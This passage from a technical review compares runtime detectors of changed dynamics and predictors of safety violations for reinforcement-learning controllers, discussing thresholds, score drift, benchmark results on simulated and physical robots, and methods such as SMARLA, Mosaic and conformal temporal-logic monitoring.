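The paper's claim that DEEDEE matches or beats heavier detectors holds for this kind of noise but not for severe disturbances on Reacher, where PEDM scored at least 0.95 in four of five tests and DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72. DEEDEE also received exactly the same score for the minor and severe versions in seven of ten tests on Pusher and Reacher. If the detector is responding to the size of the fault, these identical scores are even harder to explain than DEXTER's results.

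### Setting a threshold without faults

An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing any fault. Haider and colleagues set it to the highest score in the five held-out normal episodes. The F1 scores were 0.92 on CartPole, 0.82 on Reacher, 0.75 on Pusher and 0.60 on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah score is below the 0.67 that a monitor would get on balanced data by always raising an alarm, even though PEDM's AUROC on that task was 0.93.

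The paper attributes the missed faults on HalfCheetah to episode length. Five HalfCheetah episodes contain 5,000 steps, compared with 750 to 1,000 in the other tasks. The highest normal score sets the threshold, and it is more extreme over more steps, so the detector misses more faulty steps. Using the average normal score instead raised the F1 on HalfCheetah to 0.83 but lowered it on CartPole to 0.62, and no simple rule worked on every task.

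Even the cautious rule has a high false alarm rate per episode. If normal episodes are interchangeable, the highest score in a new one has a one in six chance of exceeding the highest in five earlier ones, however long the episodes are. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 earlier normal episodes.

DEXTER's CUSUM version sets its threshold to give a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. But in the published pseudocode, the sum can go below zero during calibration and not in operation. The sum in operation is therefore never lower than in calibration and often higher, so the real false-alarm rate may exceed 1%. This version also subtracts no slack from the score at each step. For independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, the typical size of the sum then grows with the square root of time, to about 14 after 200 normal steps and 45 after 2,000. A threshold set on short episodes would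 therefore cause too many false alarms on a machine that runs for hours.

Good ranking does not ensure a timely alarm either. In Nasvytis and colleagues' tests on Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 for detecting a severe outside force. But with the CUSUM rule, its average detection time was 201 steps, about the full length of the episode, so it almost never raised the alarm.

### Hidden conditions and absorbed faults

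Haider and colleagues tested only tasks in which the detector sees the whole state, but a real vehicle may have no sensor for the road's slope. Going down a 20% slope reduces its braking by about 2 m/s², as much as the worn brakes did in the earlier example. If the normal data include such slopes, the networks learn that braking sometimes lowers the speed by only 0.6 m/s per step, and they treat worn brakes as normal. If the data include only flat roads, every steep descent sets off an alarm. Memory can help if the vehicle was recently coasting, because its speed then reveals the slope. Otherwise the designer has to add a sensor.

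As Mittag and colleagues point out, a large error can also occur just because a step was hard to predict, such as when a robot's foot touches the ground. PEDM allows for this by predicting a larger variance at those moments, which also hides faults.

A policy can compensate for faults so well that its reward hardly changes, as on CartPole. PEDM can detect these faults because it checks the effect of each action. In the vehicle that brakes gently, it could report worn brakes long before an emergency stop. DEXTER and DEEDEE use only the states, so they would probably miss these faults. But no detector that learns from the vehicle's behaviour can check an action that the policy never takes. If the parking brake fails while the policy uses only the ordinary brakes, the detector's predictions remain correct until the vehicle needs the parking brake.

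## How much the agent-specific detectors gain

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own detector on their own choice of faults. Two 2026 studies instead compare classifier-style and agent-specific detectors on the same trajectories. In July, Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench, which covers eight detectors and nine faults in one simulated task. In November, they extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six tasks, and added a new detector of their own.

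### Nine faults on one lander

OOD-RL-Bench uses the LunarLander task, in which the agent fires the main engine, fires one of two side engines or does nothing at each step. The state is eight numbers giving the lander's position, velocity, tilt and turning rate, and whether each leg touches the ground. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy, fitted every detector to 30 normal episodes and tested each one on 20 episodes per fault. Episodes last up to 500 steps, and the fault starts a third of the way through.

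PEDM, which predicts the next state from the present state and action, had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874. The Mahalanobis distance, the tested detector most like a classifier monitor, averaged 0.649. Here it measures how far the raw state is from the normal average and ignores the policy's hidden layers. The study includes no box monitor. A detector that summarises the last few readings with simple statistics reached 0.839, so PEDM's lead doesn't depend entirely on modelling the lander's response to actions.

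The averages conceal large differences between faults:

| Fault | Where it acts | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Recording | Time-series statistics | 0.999 |
| Readings that drop to zero at random | Recording | Time-series statistics | 0.998 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Recording | Time-series statistics | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Recording | Density estimate | 0.997 |
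| Delayed readings | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck engine command | Live simulation | Density estimate | 0.919 |
| Every movement scaled up | Live simulation | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Scaling that grows over 200 steps | Live simulation | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | Live simulation | PEDM | 0.636 |

Five of the faults change only the sensor readings, so a program can add them to a stored episode. Every detector then receives the same readings, and the fault is the only difference from the normal episode. A stuck engine has to be simulated because it changes the lander's motion and the policy's next choices. In a recording edited to show a side engine firing continuously, the later states would still come from a lander with a working engine, which would fly level when it should have tipped over.

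The best detector for the stuck engine, an actuator fault, was a density estimate, which only scores how rare a state is. The Mahalanobis distance came close, with 0.889. Neither detector models the engines, but the fault soon brings the lander into positions and speeds that normal episodes rarely contain. Classifier-style scores can therefore detect a mechanical fault by its effects, but they do worse when those effects stay within the normal range, as with delayed readings.

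The high scores also depend on severe faults. In the scaling test, PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when the fault multiplied each change of state by 2.2, but 0.714 with a factor of 1.3 and 0.608 with 1.15. The worn brakes in the earlier example lose a quarter of their force, which is closer to the mild end of this range.

### Score drift and the matched-time comparison

Mittag and colleagues checked how much each detector's score changes during a normal episode by labelling the last two thirds of each fault-free episode as faulty and computing the AUROC. A detector whose scores don't drift should get 0.5. PEDM, the Mahalanobis distance and three other detectors got between 0.64 and 0.68. The density estimate got 0.376 because its scores fall during a normal landing.

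The most extreme case was the Lyapunov detector, which finds the stretch of normal data most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two diverge. It scored 0.812 on episodes without faults. Comparing steps before and after real faults within the same episode gave it an average AUROC of 0.90, just behind PEDM's 0.94. When the comparison was with clean runs at matched times, the Lyapunov detector fell to 0.54 and PEDM to 0.87.

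Subtracting the drift from the raw AUROC overcorrects when a detector already separates the faults well. AUROC can't exceed 1, so drift adds little to such a detector's score. For PEDM, the subtraction would give about 0.76, well below its matched result.

Benchmarks for time series anomaly detection have had a similar problem. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many of the anomalies in a widely used Yahoo collection are near the end of the recordings. Machines often run until they fail, so there may be no data after the last anomaly. An algorithm that always flags the final point then has an excellent chance of being right.

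Drift could also have explained DEXTER's odd results on minor faults, but Mittag and colleagues checked DEXTER for drift in six other tasks and found no significant effect.

Matching a faulty run with a clean twin has limits too. After a live fault, the two runs follow different paths. At step 300, one lander may be on the ground while the other is still in the air, and this accounts for some of the difference in scores. Mittag and colleagues deliberately count that difference as a consequence of the fault. This is reasonable, but a detector can then get credit for responding to a late landing. A real machine also has no clean twin, so the comparison is useful for evaluating detectors but not for running them.

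### The ACTI score

The new detector in the November study, action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI), is meant to distinguish faults from steps that are merely hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues reasoned that a hard step should be hard to predict both forward and backward in time, so comparing the two directions might cancel out the difficulty and reveal the fault.

ACTI uses two small networks. The forward network predicts the change of state from the present state and the action. The reverse network receives the next state and the same action, and predicts the change back to the present state. The errors of each network on normal data turn its prediction into a probability density, called q_f for the forward network and q_r for the reverse one. The raw score at step t is

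iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ).

The detector then compares iₜ with its mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same step of normal episodes:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t).

The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z. A forward-only version replaces iₜ with −log q_f and keeps everything else the same, so comparing the two versions tests whether the reverse network helps.

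The worn brakes illustrate the difference. Suppose a normal braking step changes the measured speed by −0.8 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.07 m/s, and worn brakes change it by −0.6 m/s. Apart from a constant, the forward-only score is the squared error divided by twice the variance. It averages 0.5 in a normal step, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and rises to about 4.6 with worn brakes, which raises z from 0.7 to about 6.

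The full ACTI score misses the fault completely in this example. The reverse network predicts that the speed one step earlier was 0.8 m/s higher, but it was only 0.6 m/s higher. This error is as large as the forward network's, so the two terms cancel. In systems with many variables, the two networks make different errors and some signal remains, but the subtraction can still remove part of the fault along with the difficulty of prediction.

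In the experiments, the reverse network brought no benefit. The AUROC of the two versions differed by a statistically insignificant 0.002, and the forward-only version raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version over the one with the reverse network, which gave the paper its title. They suggest that comparing each score with the normal average for its step may already remove much of the difficulty that the reverse network was meant to cancel.

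That step-by-step normalisation makes matching usable in operation, since it needs only averages from past normal runs. It raised the AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the detection delay by 16 steps. However, it requires episodes that follow a similar schedule. A car's journeys in traffic do not, so there is no typical score for a given step. In the robot-arm tests in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, thresholds set for each time step were more accurate than a constant one, but they raised more false alarms when the robot did its subtasks in a different order or at an uneven pace.

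### Fifteen detectors on six tasks

The November study uses LunarLander, the swinging arm Acrobot, three simulated walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for each task and repeated the procedure for every policy. Before running any detector, they set five severity levels for each fault by measuring how much it changed the trajectories, so they could not choose levels that suited their own method. They also decided on the three main comparisons in advance.

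The main results cover the four faults that met the study's conditions in every task: noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. The table gives the matched-time AUROC for five of the detectors.

| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.753 | 0.645 | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
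| DEXTER | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.838 | 0.905 |
| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.805 | 0.917 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.908 | 0.949 |
| ACTI | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.958 |

The gain over the Mahalanobis distance varies widely. PEDM leads by only 0.022 on Humanoid and 0.008 on Breakout. On Acrobot it leads by 0.259, probably because a swinging arm passes through so many positions and speeds in normal operation that few states look unusual. ACTI helps most with weak faults. At the lowest severity level, it had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM. At the higher levels, ACTI led the other transition models by only 0.01 to 0.02.

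### Where the gain comes from

ACTI's mean AUROC is 0.131 higher than that of the Mahalanobis distance. The version without actions achieves more than nine tenths of this gain. Including the action added only 0.010, but the improvement was consistent across tasks, and detection was also about six steps faster. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 at the middle severity level but lengthened the delay by four steps.

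ACTI's lead over PEDM is 0.041, almost exactly what the averaging contributes. Mittag and colleagues don't report results for PEDM with the same averaging, so their study doesn't establish that ACTI's model of the dynamics is better. They do test a Mahalanobis distance on the state and action together, with the same normalisation and averaging as ACTI. It scored 0.862, so a classifier-style score with those steps closes about a quarter of the gap.

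An earlier pilot estimated the gain from including the action at 0.09 instead of 0.010. It used a single policy and compared steps within the same episode. In the later check on clean episodes, ACTI's scores drifted significantly, but those of the version without actions did not. The pilot's unmatched comparison would therefore have favoured ACTI even if the action had added no useful information.

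Knowing the action adds little partly because three of the four faults chosen for the main comparison alter recorded readings, which a detector can find without knowing the action. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s affects the braking vehicle's speed sensor. Each reading looks plausible on its own, but successive readings typically differ by about 1.4 m/s, and the vehicle can't change its speed by more than 0.8 m/s in one step. A detector can therefore treat jumps of that size as suspicious without knowing whether the vehicle was braking.

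The policies also matter because they nearly always choose the same action in a given state, apart from some random exploration, so a network that receives the state can usually infer the action. If the vehicle always brakes within 30 m of an obstacle, the distance alone is enough. If it instead slows down gently by braking in half of the steps, the state may not show which steps those are. A detector that does not receive the action then has to accept speed changes of both 0 and −0.8 m/s, so the −0.6 m/s change from worn brakes looks normal. Mittag and colleagues also expect the action to help more when a policy's choices vary more, but they did not test this.

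The faults that are hardest to detect are mostly missing from the comparison. Delayed readings and action-dependent dynamics each failed to qualify in four of the six tasks. For delayed readings, the reason was always that a greater delay sometimes had a smaller effect. This may be because running and swinging are repetitive, so a reading that is one full cycle late is nearly correct. The study reports the remaining usable combinations separately, and a selection gives a less uniform picture:

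| Task and fault | Mahalanobis | PEDM | ACTI without actions | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, delayed readings | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| LunarLander, gradual scaling | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Acrobot, constant scaling | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot, action-dependent scaling | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Breakout, gradual scaling | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Breakout, delayed readings | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
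| Breakout, action-dependent scaling | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

For delayed readings on LunarLander, knowing the action raises the detector's score by about 0.16, from close to chance, because the main clue is the mismatch between the engine command and the late reading. Yet knowing the action adds almost nothing for the action-dependent faults, which the researchers designed to test its value. The average gain of 0.010 is therefore a fair summary of the four main faults, but not a reliable estimate for a particular fault.

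The table also supports agent-specific detectors more strongly than the main results do. On Acrobot, the Mahalanobis distance can barely detect scaled movements, while PEDM detects them almost perfectly. The version of ACTI without actions does nearly as well as PEDM, so most of that gain comes from checking changes of state instead of single states.

### From ranking to alarms

Most detectors in the November study raise an alarm when the score exceeds 95% of normal scores. With this rule, the average detection delay was 11 steps for ACTI, 12.5 for PEDM and 53 for the Mahalanobis distance. The short delays are less impressive than they look, because the rule also flags about one normal step in 20.

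In the July study, PEDM's threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, as Haider and colleagues recommend. The average delay was then 272 steps, with episodes that never triggered an alarm counted as the maximum of 334. For the fault tied to the main engine, PEDM never raised an alarm after the fault began. The time-series statistics, with a less strict threshold, took 49 steps on average. The two studies used different faults, but much of the gap between 12.5 and 272 steps must come from the threshold.

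No choice of threshold removes the problem. At thresholds that caught 95% of faulty steps in the November tests, ACTI also rejected 13% of normal steps, PEDM 22% and the Mahalanobis distance 39%. The agent-specific detectors raise far fewer false alarms, but even ACTI's rate is much too high for a machine that has to respond to every alarm.

### Evidence from physical machines

The same three researchers conducted both studies and designed the faults and one of the detectors. They took unusual care to avoid favouring their detector, and they published a negative result about its central idea. The detectors' relative performance is therefore informative for these simulators. The absolute numbers are unlikely to carry over to a physical plant, where several faults can occur together, parts wear out gradually and sensors are noisy. Scaling a lander's movements in a simulator also only roughly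 imitates a damaged engine.

In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test on hardware. They monitored reinforcement learning policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in 15 normal runs and 63 runs with problems such as pushes, extra weight, delays and motor failures. Their detector, RAPT, uses a recurrent network that passes recent sensor readings through a narrow layer, which discourages plain copying, and then reconstructs the current readings. It calculates an error for each reading and raises an alarm if any single error or the average of all of them is too large.

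RAPT, with an added check that every reading stays within its normal range, detected 56 of the 63 problems and raised one false alarm in the 15 normal runs. Three general-purpose anomaly detectors found between 16 and 18 problems, with two to nine false alarms. The advantage is large, but with only 15 normal runs, RAPT's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 30%. Munn and colleagues were also testing their own detector, and they did not compare it with PEDM or the Mahalanobis distance.

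In simulated tests of RAPT, as in the November study, the action added little. A version that predicts each reading from the previous reading and action worked best on only one of four tasks, walking at a commanded speed, and reconstruction without the action worked better on the others. The largest improvement came from using the worst single reading instead of the average, which increased the detection rate by 14%. Memory of earlier steps added 8.5%. Box monitors also check each value separately, and the added range check is in effect a box around the raw readings. It accounted for 2 of the 56 detections on the real robot, and in simulation it roughly doubled the detection rate of two of the weaker detectors.

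Tests on robot arms are further evidence that using several steps helps, although the arms' policies mostly learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors to recognise failing runs from a network's predictions of what the cameras would show next. On two real arms, a detector that used the sequence of predictions had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.93 in three of four settings. A detector that received the same predictions one step at a time scored 0.50 to 0.59. The predictions already took the robot's planned actions into account, so knowing the actions was of little use without the history.

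Better models of the dynamics may bring smaller gains once the alternatives are also learned from data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre. Its detector predicts the next camera images and joint readings from a history of states and actions. The detector outperformed simple statistical methods by a wide margin, but its failure detection rate was only 3.8% better than the next-best learned method's. None of these three teams tested PEDM or ACTI, so the size of those detectors' advantage on a physical machine is still unknown.

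## Predicting a safety violation before it happens

A detector of changed dynamics should report worn brakes even on an empty road, where they pose no immediate danger. It would not report a vehicle with good brakes that gets too close to an obstacle to stop, because the vehicle is responding normally. Violation prediction means forecasting an unsafe state later in the episode. Normal runs contain no examples of unsafe states, so a designer needs recordings of episodes that went wrong, a model that can simulate the system's future behavior, or an assumption that failures follow unfamiliar inputs.

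SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving software by Stocco and colleagues, relies on that last assumption. An autoencoder trained on images from normal driving reconstructs the camera images, and the monitor tracks the reconstruction error over time. Zolfagharian and colleagues cite it as identifying 77% of violations up to six seconds ahead. The method suits failures caused by unfamiliar scenery much better than those where the scene looks ordinary but the car is going too fast to stop. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained their own monitor, SMARLA, on both safe and unsafe episodes, and used the agent's Q-values instead of images.

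### Grouping states by their Q-values

To build SMARLA, engineers run the trained agent from many random starting states and record the Q-values at every step. They label each whole episode as safe or unsafe, so they don't have to mark the step where it started to go wrong.

Two states rarely have exactly the same Q-values, so SMARLA sorts the values into buckets of width d. States s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if, for every action a,

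⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take two actions and d = 2. The Q-values (3.2, 7.9) become (1.6, 3.95) after division and (2, 4) after rounding. The values (3.9, 7.1) also give (2, 4), so the two states share a group, while (4.1, 7.9) gives (3, 4). A group can mix states in which the agent would act differently. For example, (3.2, 3.9) and (3.9, 3.2) both map to (2, 2), although the agent prefers a different action in each.

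Each episode then becomes a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every group that the agent visited. A random forest learns to classify these lists. It averages the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the episodes, to estimate the probability of a violation. During operation, the list starts as all zeros, and an entry changes to one when the agent first enters the corresponding group. The forest updates the probability at every step, which takes a few milliseconds.

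If d is very small, the buckets are so narrow that episodes have few groups in common and the forest has little to learn from, while a very large d puts safe and dangerous states in the same group. The right width also depends on the scale of the reward. Zolfagharian and colleagues used 0.11 for balancing a pole, 5 for a car climbing a hill and 0.2 for highway driving, where 115,730 recorded states were reduced to 136 groups.

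### Results on three tasks

In Cart-Pole, an episode is unsafe if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, which happened in 215 of the 2,200 training episodes. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the violation is leaving the track on the left, which happened in 279 of 2,200 training episodes. In Highway Driving, the agent drives among other cars for up to 30 steps, and the violation is a collision, which happened in 222 of 4,000 training episodes. The test used 1,000 new episodes per task.

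Zolfagharian and colleagues compared three alarm rules. All three use the average p of the trees' outputs and its 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs and m is the number of trees. The first rule raises the alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, the second when p does, and the third when the lower end does. The table gives the average number of steps left before the violation, followed by the number of false alarms.

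| Value that must reach 50% | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end | 104.5 / 11 | 74.2 / 2 | 3.1 / 46 |
| Average p | 96.5 / 2 | 62.7 / 1 | 2.9 / 40 |
| Lower end | 83.4 / 0 | 50.8 / 1 | 3.0 / 38 |

Using the upper end, the rule the paper prefers, SMARLA predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole and all 132 in Mountain-Car. The lead times were long, at least 67 steps in Cart-Pole and 57 in Mountain-Car.

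The results are much weaker on Highway Driving, the task most like driving a real vehicle. SMARLA predicted 40 of 59 collisions, and 46 of its 86 alarms were false. Its warnings came three steps before the collision on average, and sometimes only one. The published F1 score, averaged over safe and unsafe episodes, is 85%, but these counts give about 76%. The published score is probably higher because it uses the probability at a single step, so an alarm that has cleared by then doesn't count as false. On a real vehicle it would count, because the brakes would already be on. The score also doesn't level off until step 12, while the collisions SMARLA predicted happened at about step 7 on average.

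Recording how often the agent visited each group, instead of only whether it did, raised the F1 score in Highway Driving to 92% by step 20. It also increased false alarms from 46 to 67 under the preferred rule.

One highway episode shows the method at its best. The agent moved into the right-hand lane to collect a reward and approached a slower car. Nothing about the scene was unusual. The predicted probability of a safety violation began to rise at step 12 and passed 50% at step 14, before the collision.

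Using the upper end of the interval is hard to justify from the table. In Cart-Pole, it lengthens the 96-step warning by 8 steps but causes nine more false alarms, and on the highway it adds almost no time. The interval's name is also misleading, because the interval measures how precisely the trees determine their average, so it shrinks as engineers add trees, even if the forest predicts no better. When 45% of the trees vote "unsafe", the upper end is 55% with 100 trees, which triggers the alarm, but 48% with 1,000 trees, which does not. Lowering the threshold on p would have the same effect more transparently.

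### What Q-values can miss

SMARLA requires a short list of possible actions, a deterministic policy and an agent trained by Q-learning. These requirements exclude the InnoCube network. SMARLA also requires examples of failure, which become scarce as agents improve. An agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes would need about two million episodes to produce 200 unsafe ones. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest taking some unsafe episodes from late in training, although those come from a slightly different policy.

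The list of visited groups does not record their order. If a vehicle has a near miss and recovers, the entry for that near miss stays on the list until the episode ends, and only the groups the vehicle visits afterwards can lower the predicted probability of a violation.

The Q-values may also be a poor guide to safety. The Cart-Pole agent gets one point per step, so it loses the same future reward whether the cart crosses the boundary, which is a safety violation, or the pole falls over, which isn't. The test hardly required SMARLA to distinguish the two. Runs lasted 193 of 200 steps on average, so there can have been few failures besides the 99 violations.

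Q-values can also be out of date. Suppose the vehicle with worn brakes, which can now slow it by only 6 m/s², starts braking 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. This is 3 m too late to avoid a collision. Q-values learned with good brakes, even if perfectly accurate for those brakes, would not indicate a certain collision until the vehicle was 10 m away, 1.2 seconds after it began to brake. Values trained specifically to measure safety can fail too. In experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter that relied on approximate learned values allowed some violations, while one that simulated the future allowed none.

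When the agent enters a group that never occurred in training, SMARLA ignores that group. Zolfagharian and colleagues mention stopping the agent as the alternative, but found that in test episodes from the same simulator, unknown groups were rare and the predictions still worked. On a changed plant, unknown groups may be the best evidence available, so it makes sense to also run a detector of changed dynamics.

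### Mosaic: probabilities from an abstract model

In *Mosaic*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2023) estimate how the whole system moves from state to state, instead of relying on the agent's own estimates. They record 20,000 simulated runs and compress each state to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals gives a grid of 1,000 cells. A classifier then splits cells that mix safe and unsafe states. They round the actions to whole numbers and count how often each action led from one cell to another, which produces a small Markov decision process.

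Suppose 50 recorded steps of braking started in cell A. Ten led to cell B and the rest to cells where no collision was possible within a step. Of 20 recorded steps from B, 15 ended in a collision. The probability of a collision within two steps of A is then 10/50 × 15/20 = 0.15. A probabilistic model checker does this calculation over all paths through the grid. In the tests, the monitor checked every five seconds whether the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within ten steps was above 80%. If it was, a conventional controller took over.

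The grid limits accuracy because the model gives every state in a cell the same probability. A cell for 20–30 m and 18–20 m/s would contain both vehicles that can still stop and vehicles that can't. The cells' safe and unsafe labels matched the true state in 92% of cases on average, but in only 86% for adaptive cruise control, which has more variables than the other two systems. The timing would also have to change for fast vehicles, since a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 150 m in five seconds. One query takes about 0.1 seconds, which Xie and colleagues call negligible compared with the simulation time, but that is a whole step in a loop that runs ten times a second.

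Mosaic works for reinforcement learning agents and for other controllers. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that it "does not specifically address RL environments", which is true only in that sense. Five of the nine controllers tested were trained with deep reinforcement learning, using the algorithms DDPG, SAC and TD3. All three are designed for continuous actions, which SMARLA can't handle. The other four networks were trained on data from conventional controllers. The table shows the share of time steps that met the safety requirement.

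| System | Controller | Network alone | With Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | DDPG | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Cruise control | SAC | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Cruise control | TD3 | 85.4% | 92.4% |
| Cruise control | Two supervised networks | 51.1%, 53.1% | 97.5%, 97.3% |
| Chemical reactor | DDPG | 83.6% | 100% |
| Chemical reactor | TD3 | 100% | 100% |
| Fuel control | Two supervised networks | 84.5%, 78.6% | 75.9%, 70.0% |

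Three of the five reinforcement learning controllers became safer, and the other two stayed as safe as before. All five also did their task better, some slightly and some by a lot. Fuel control got worse because its conventional controller met the requirement in only 72% of steps, so handing over to it did harm regardless of how good the prediction was. One of the supervised cruise-control networks became far safer, but it spent only 64% of the time near its target speed, down from 91%.

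These figures measure the prediction and the conventional controller together. Xie and colleagues report neither false alarms nor lead times, and Zolfagharian and colleagues did not compare SMARLA with methods that need a model of the environment, so it is unclear which of the two predicts violations better. The difference in effort is also smaller than the label "model-free" suggests, since SMARLA needs thousands of simulated episodes too.

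Xie and colleagues use the same abstract model before deployment to search for inputs that make the system fail. For cruise control, an input is a speed profile of the car in front. The search starts from random profiles and changes them step by step to reduce the safety margin. The model checker tests each profile on the abstract model, and those that might lead to an unsafe region go into a queue as starting points for further search. Ten of the 16 test problems concerned cruise control, and each method had 30 attempts per problem. Random sampling found a failure in 24 of these 300 attempts, the established tool Breach in 86, and Mosaic in 144. A version of Mosaic that filled the queue at random found a failure in 112, so the combination of queue and step-by-step search contributed more of the improvement over random sampling than the model checker did.

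### Allowing for rare transitions

An abstract model built from counts is least reliable in dangerous cells, because the recorded runs rarely enter them. If the runs entered such a cell only three times and came out safely each time, the estimated risk is zero. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval that narrows with more data. The monitor then calculates the highest risk consistent with those intervals.

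Suppose the interval for a transition's probability starts at 0.01 to 0.99, and this initial guess has the weight of ten observations. If 2 of 20 recorded steps make the transition, the lower end becomes (10 × 0.01 + 2)/30 = 0.07 and the upper end (10 × 0.99 + 2)/30 = 0.40. The monitor therefore allows for a probability as high as 0.40, although the observed share is only 0.10. With 200 transitions in 2,000 steps, the interval would narrow to 0.100–0.104.

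The models also allow for states that the monitor can't observe directly. In one test, an aircraft approaches a runway that ground vehicles are crossing, and the monitor receives only noisy readings of their positions. Because the tests use known models, Skurka and colleagues could compare each monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities. In a test with two robots, a model without intervals underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed sequences, while the version with intervals almost always overestimated it. Directing new simulations to poorly explored parts of the model sometimes reduced the amount of data needed by about a third.

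So far, the method has worked well only on small models, with about 100 to 2,200 states. With 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and with 21,520 the learning did not finish in 12 hours. The designer also has to know which states exist and which transitions are possible. None of the tests involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a related monitor for agents based on language models and tests it on driving and household-style robot tasks. This monitor learns a Markov chain and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

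### A guaranteed margin for forecasts

Another approach is to forecast the trajectory with any suitable program and then work out how wrong the forecast might be. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) does this for requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time, such as "for the next five seconds, the distance stays at or above 2 m". Each requirement has a robustness, ρ, which in this example is the smallest distance during the five seconds minus 2 m, so a negative value means a violation.

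The designer first makes forecasts for K recorded runs and subtracts the actual robustness from the predicted one. A large difference means that the forecast was too optimistic. After sorting the differences from smallest to largest, the designer takes the one at position

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and calls it C. In a new run, the actual robustness is at least the predicted robustness minus C, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest difference. Suppose it is 3 m. If the forecast robustness is 5 m, the vehicle should keep a margin of at least 2 m. If the forecast is 2 m, the margin could be as low as −1 m, and the monitor raises an alarm. The forecasting program can be a neural network of any quality, because poor forecasts only make C larger and alarms more frequent. A second version of the method calculates a margin for every forecast state, which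 makes it possible to see what part of the requirement is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues tested both on simulations of an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

The guarantee is weaker for rare accidents because it is an average over all runs. With δ = 0.05, the forecast may be too optimistic by more than C in 5% of runs. If 1% of runs end in a collision, the monitor could miss every collision without breaking the guarantee. Reducing δ to 0.001 would help but requires at least 999 recorded runs. The guarantee also covers a single forecast made at a fixed time, not a whole episode with a new forecast at every step.

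It also assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption and extends earlier work to groups of machines such as drone swarms. Its guarantee holds if the statistical distance between the simulator's trajectories and the real ones is at most ε. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With this distance, a simple correction is to calibrate for δ − ε instead of δ. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, C becomes the 98th smallest of the 99 differences instead of the 95th.

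The correction works for occasional deviations, such as ice on 3% of journeys. Worn brakes affect every journey, and after enough braking steps the trajectories hardly overlap with normal ones, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1. Once ε reaches δ, the correction no longer gives a finite margin. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious.

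A designer who has some data from the real system can also give the recorded runs different weights. If steep descents make up 10% of the recorded runs but 50% of actual journeys, each recorded descent gets a weight of five. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights for temporal-logic formulas learned from trajectories. Weighting can't help with conditions that never occur in the recordings.

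### Failure predictors for robot policies

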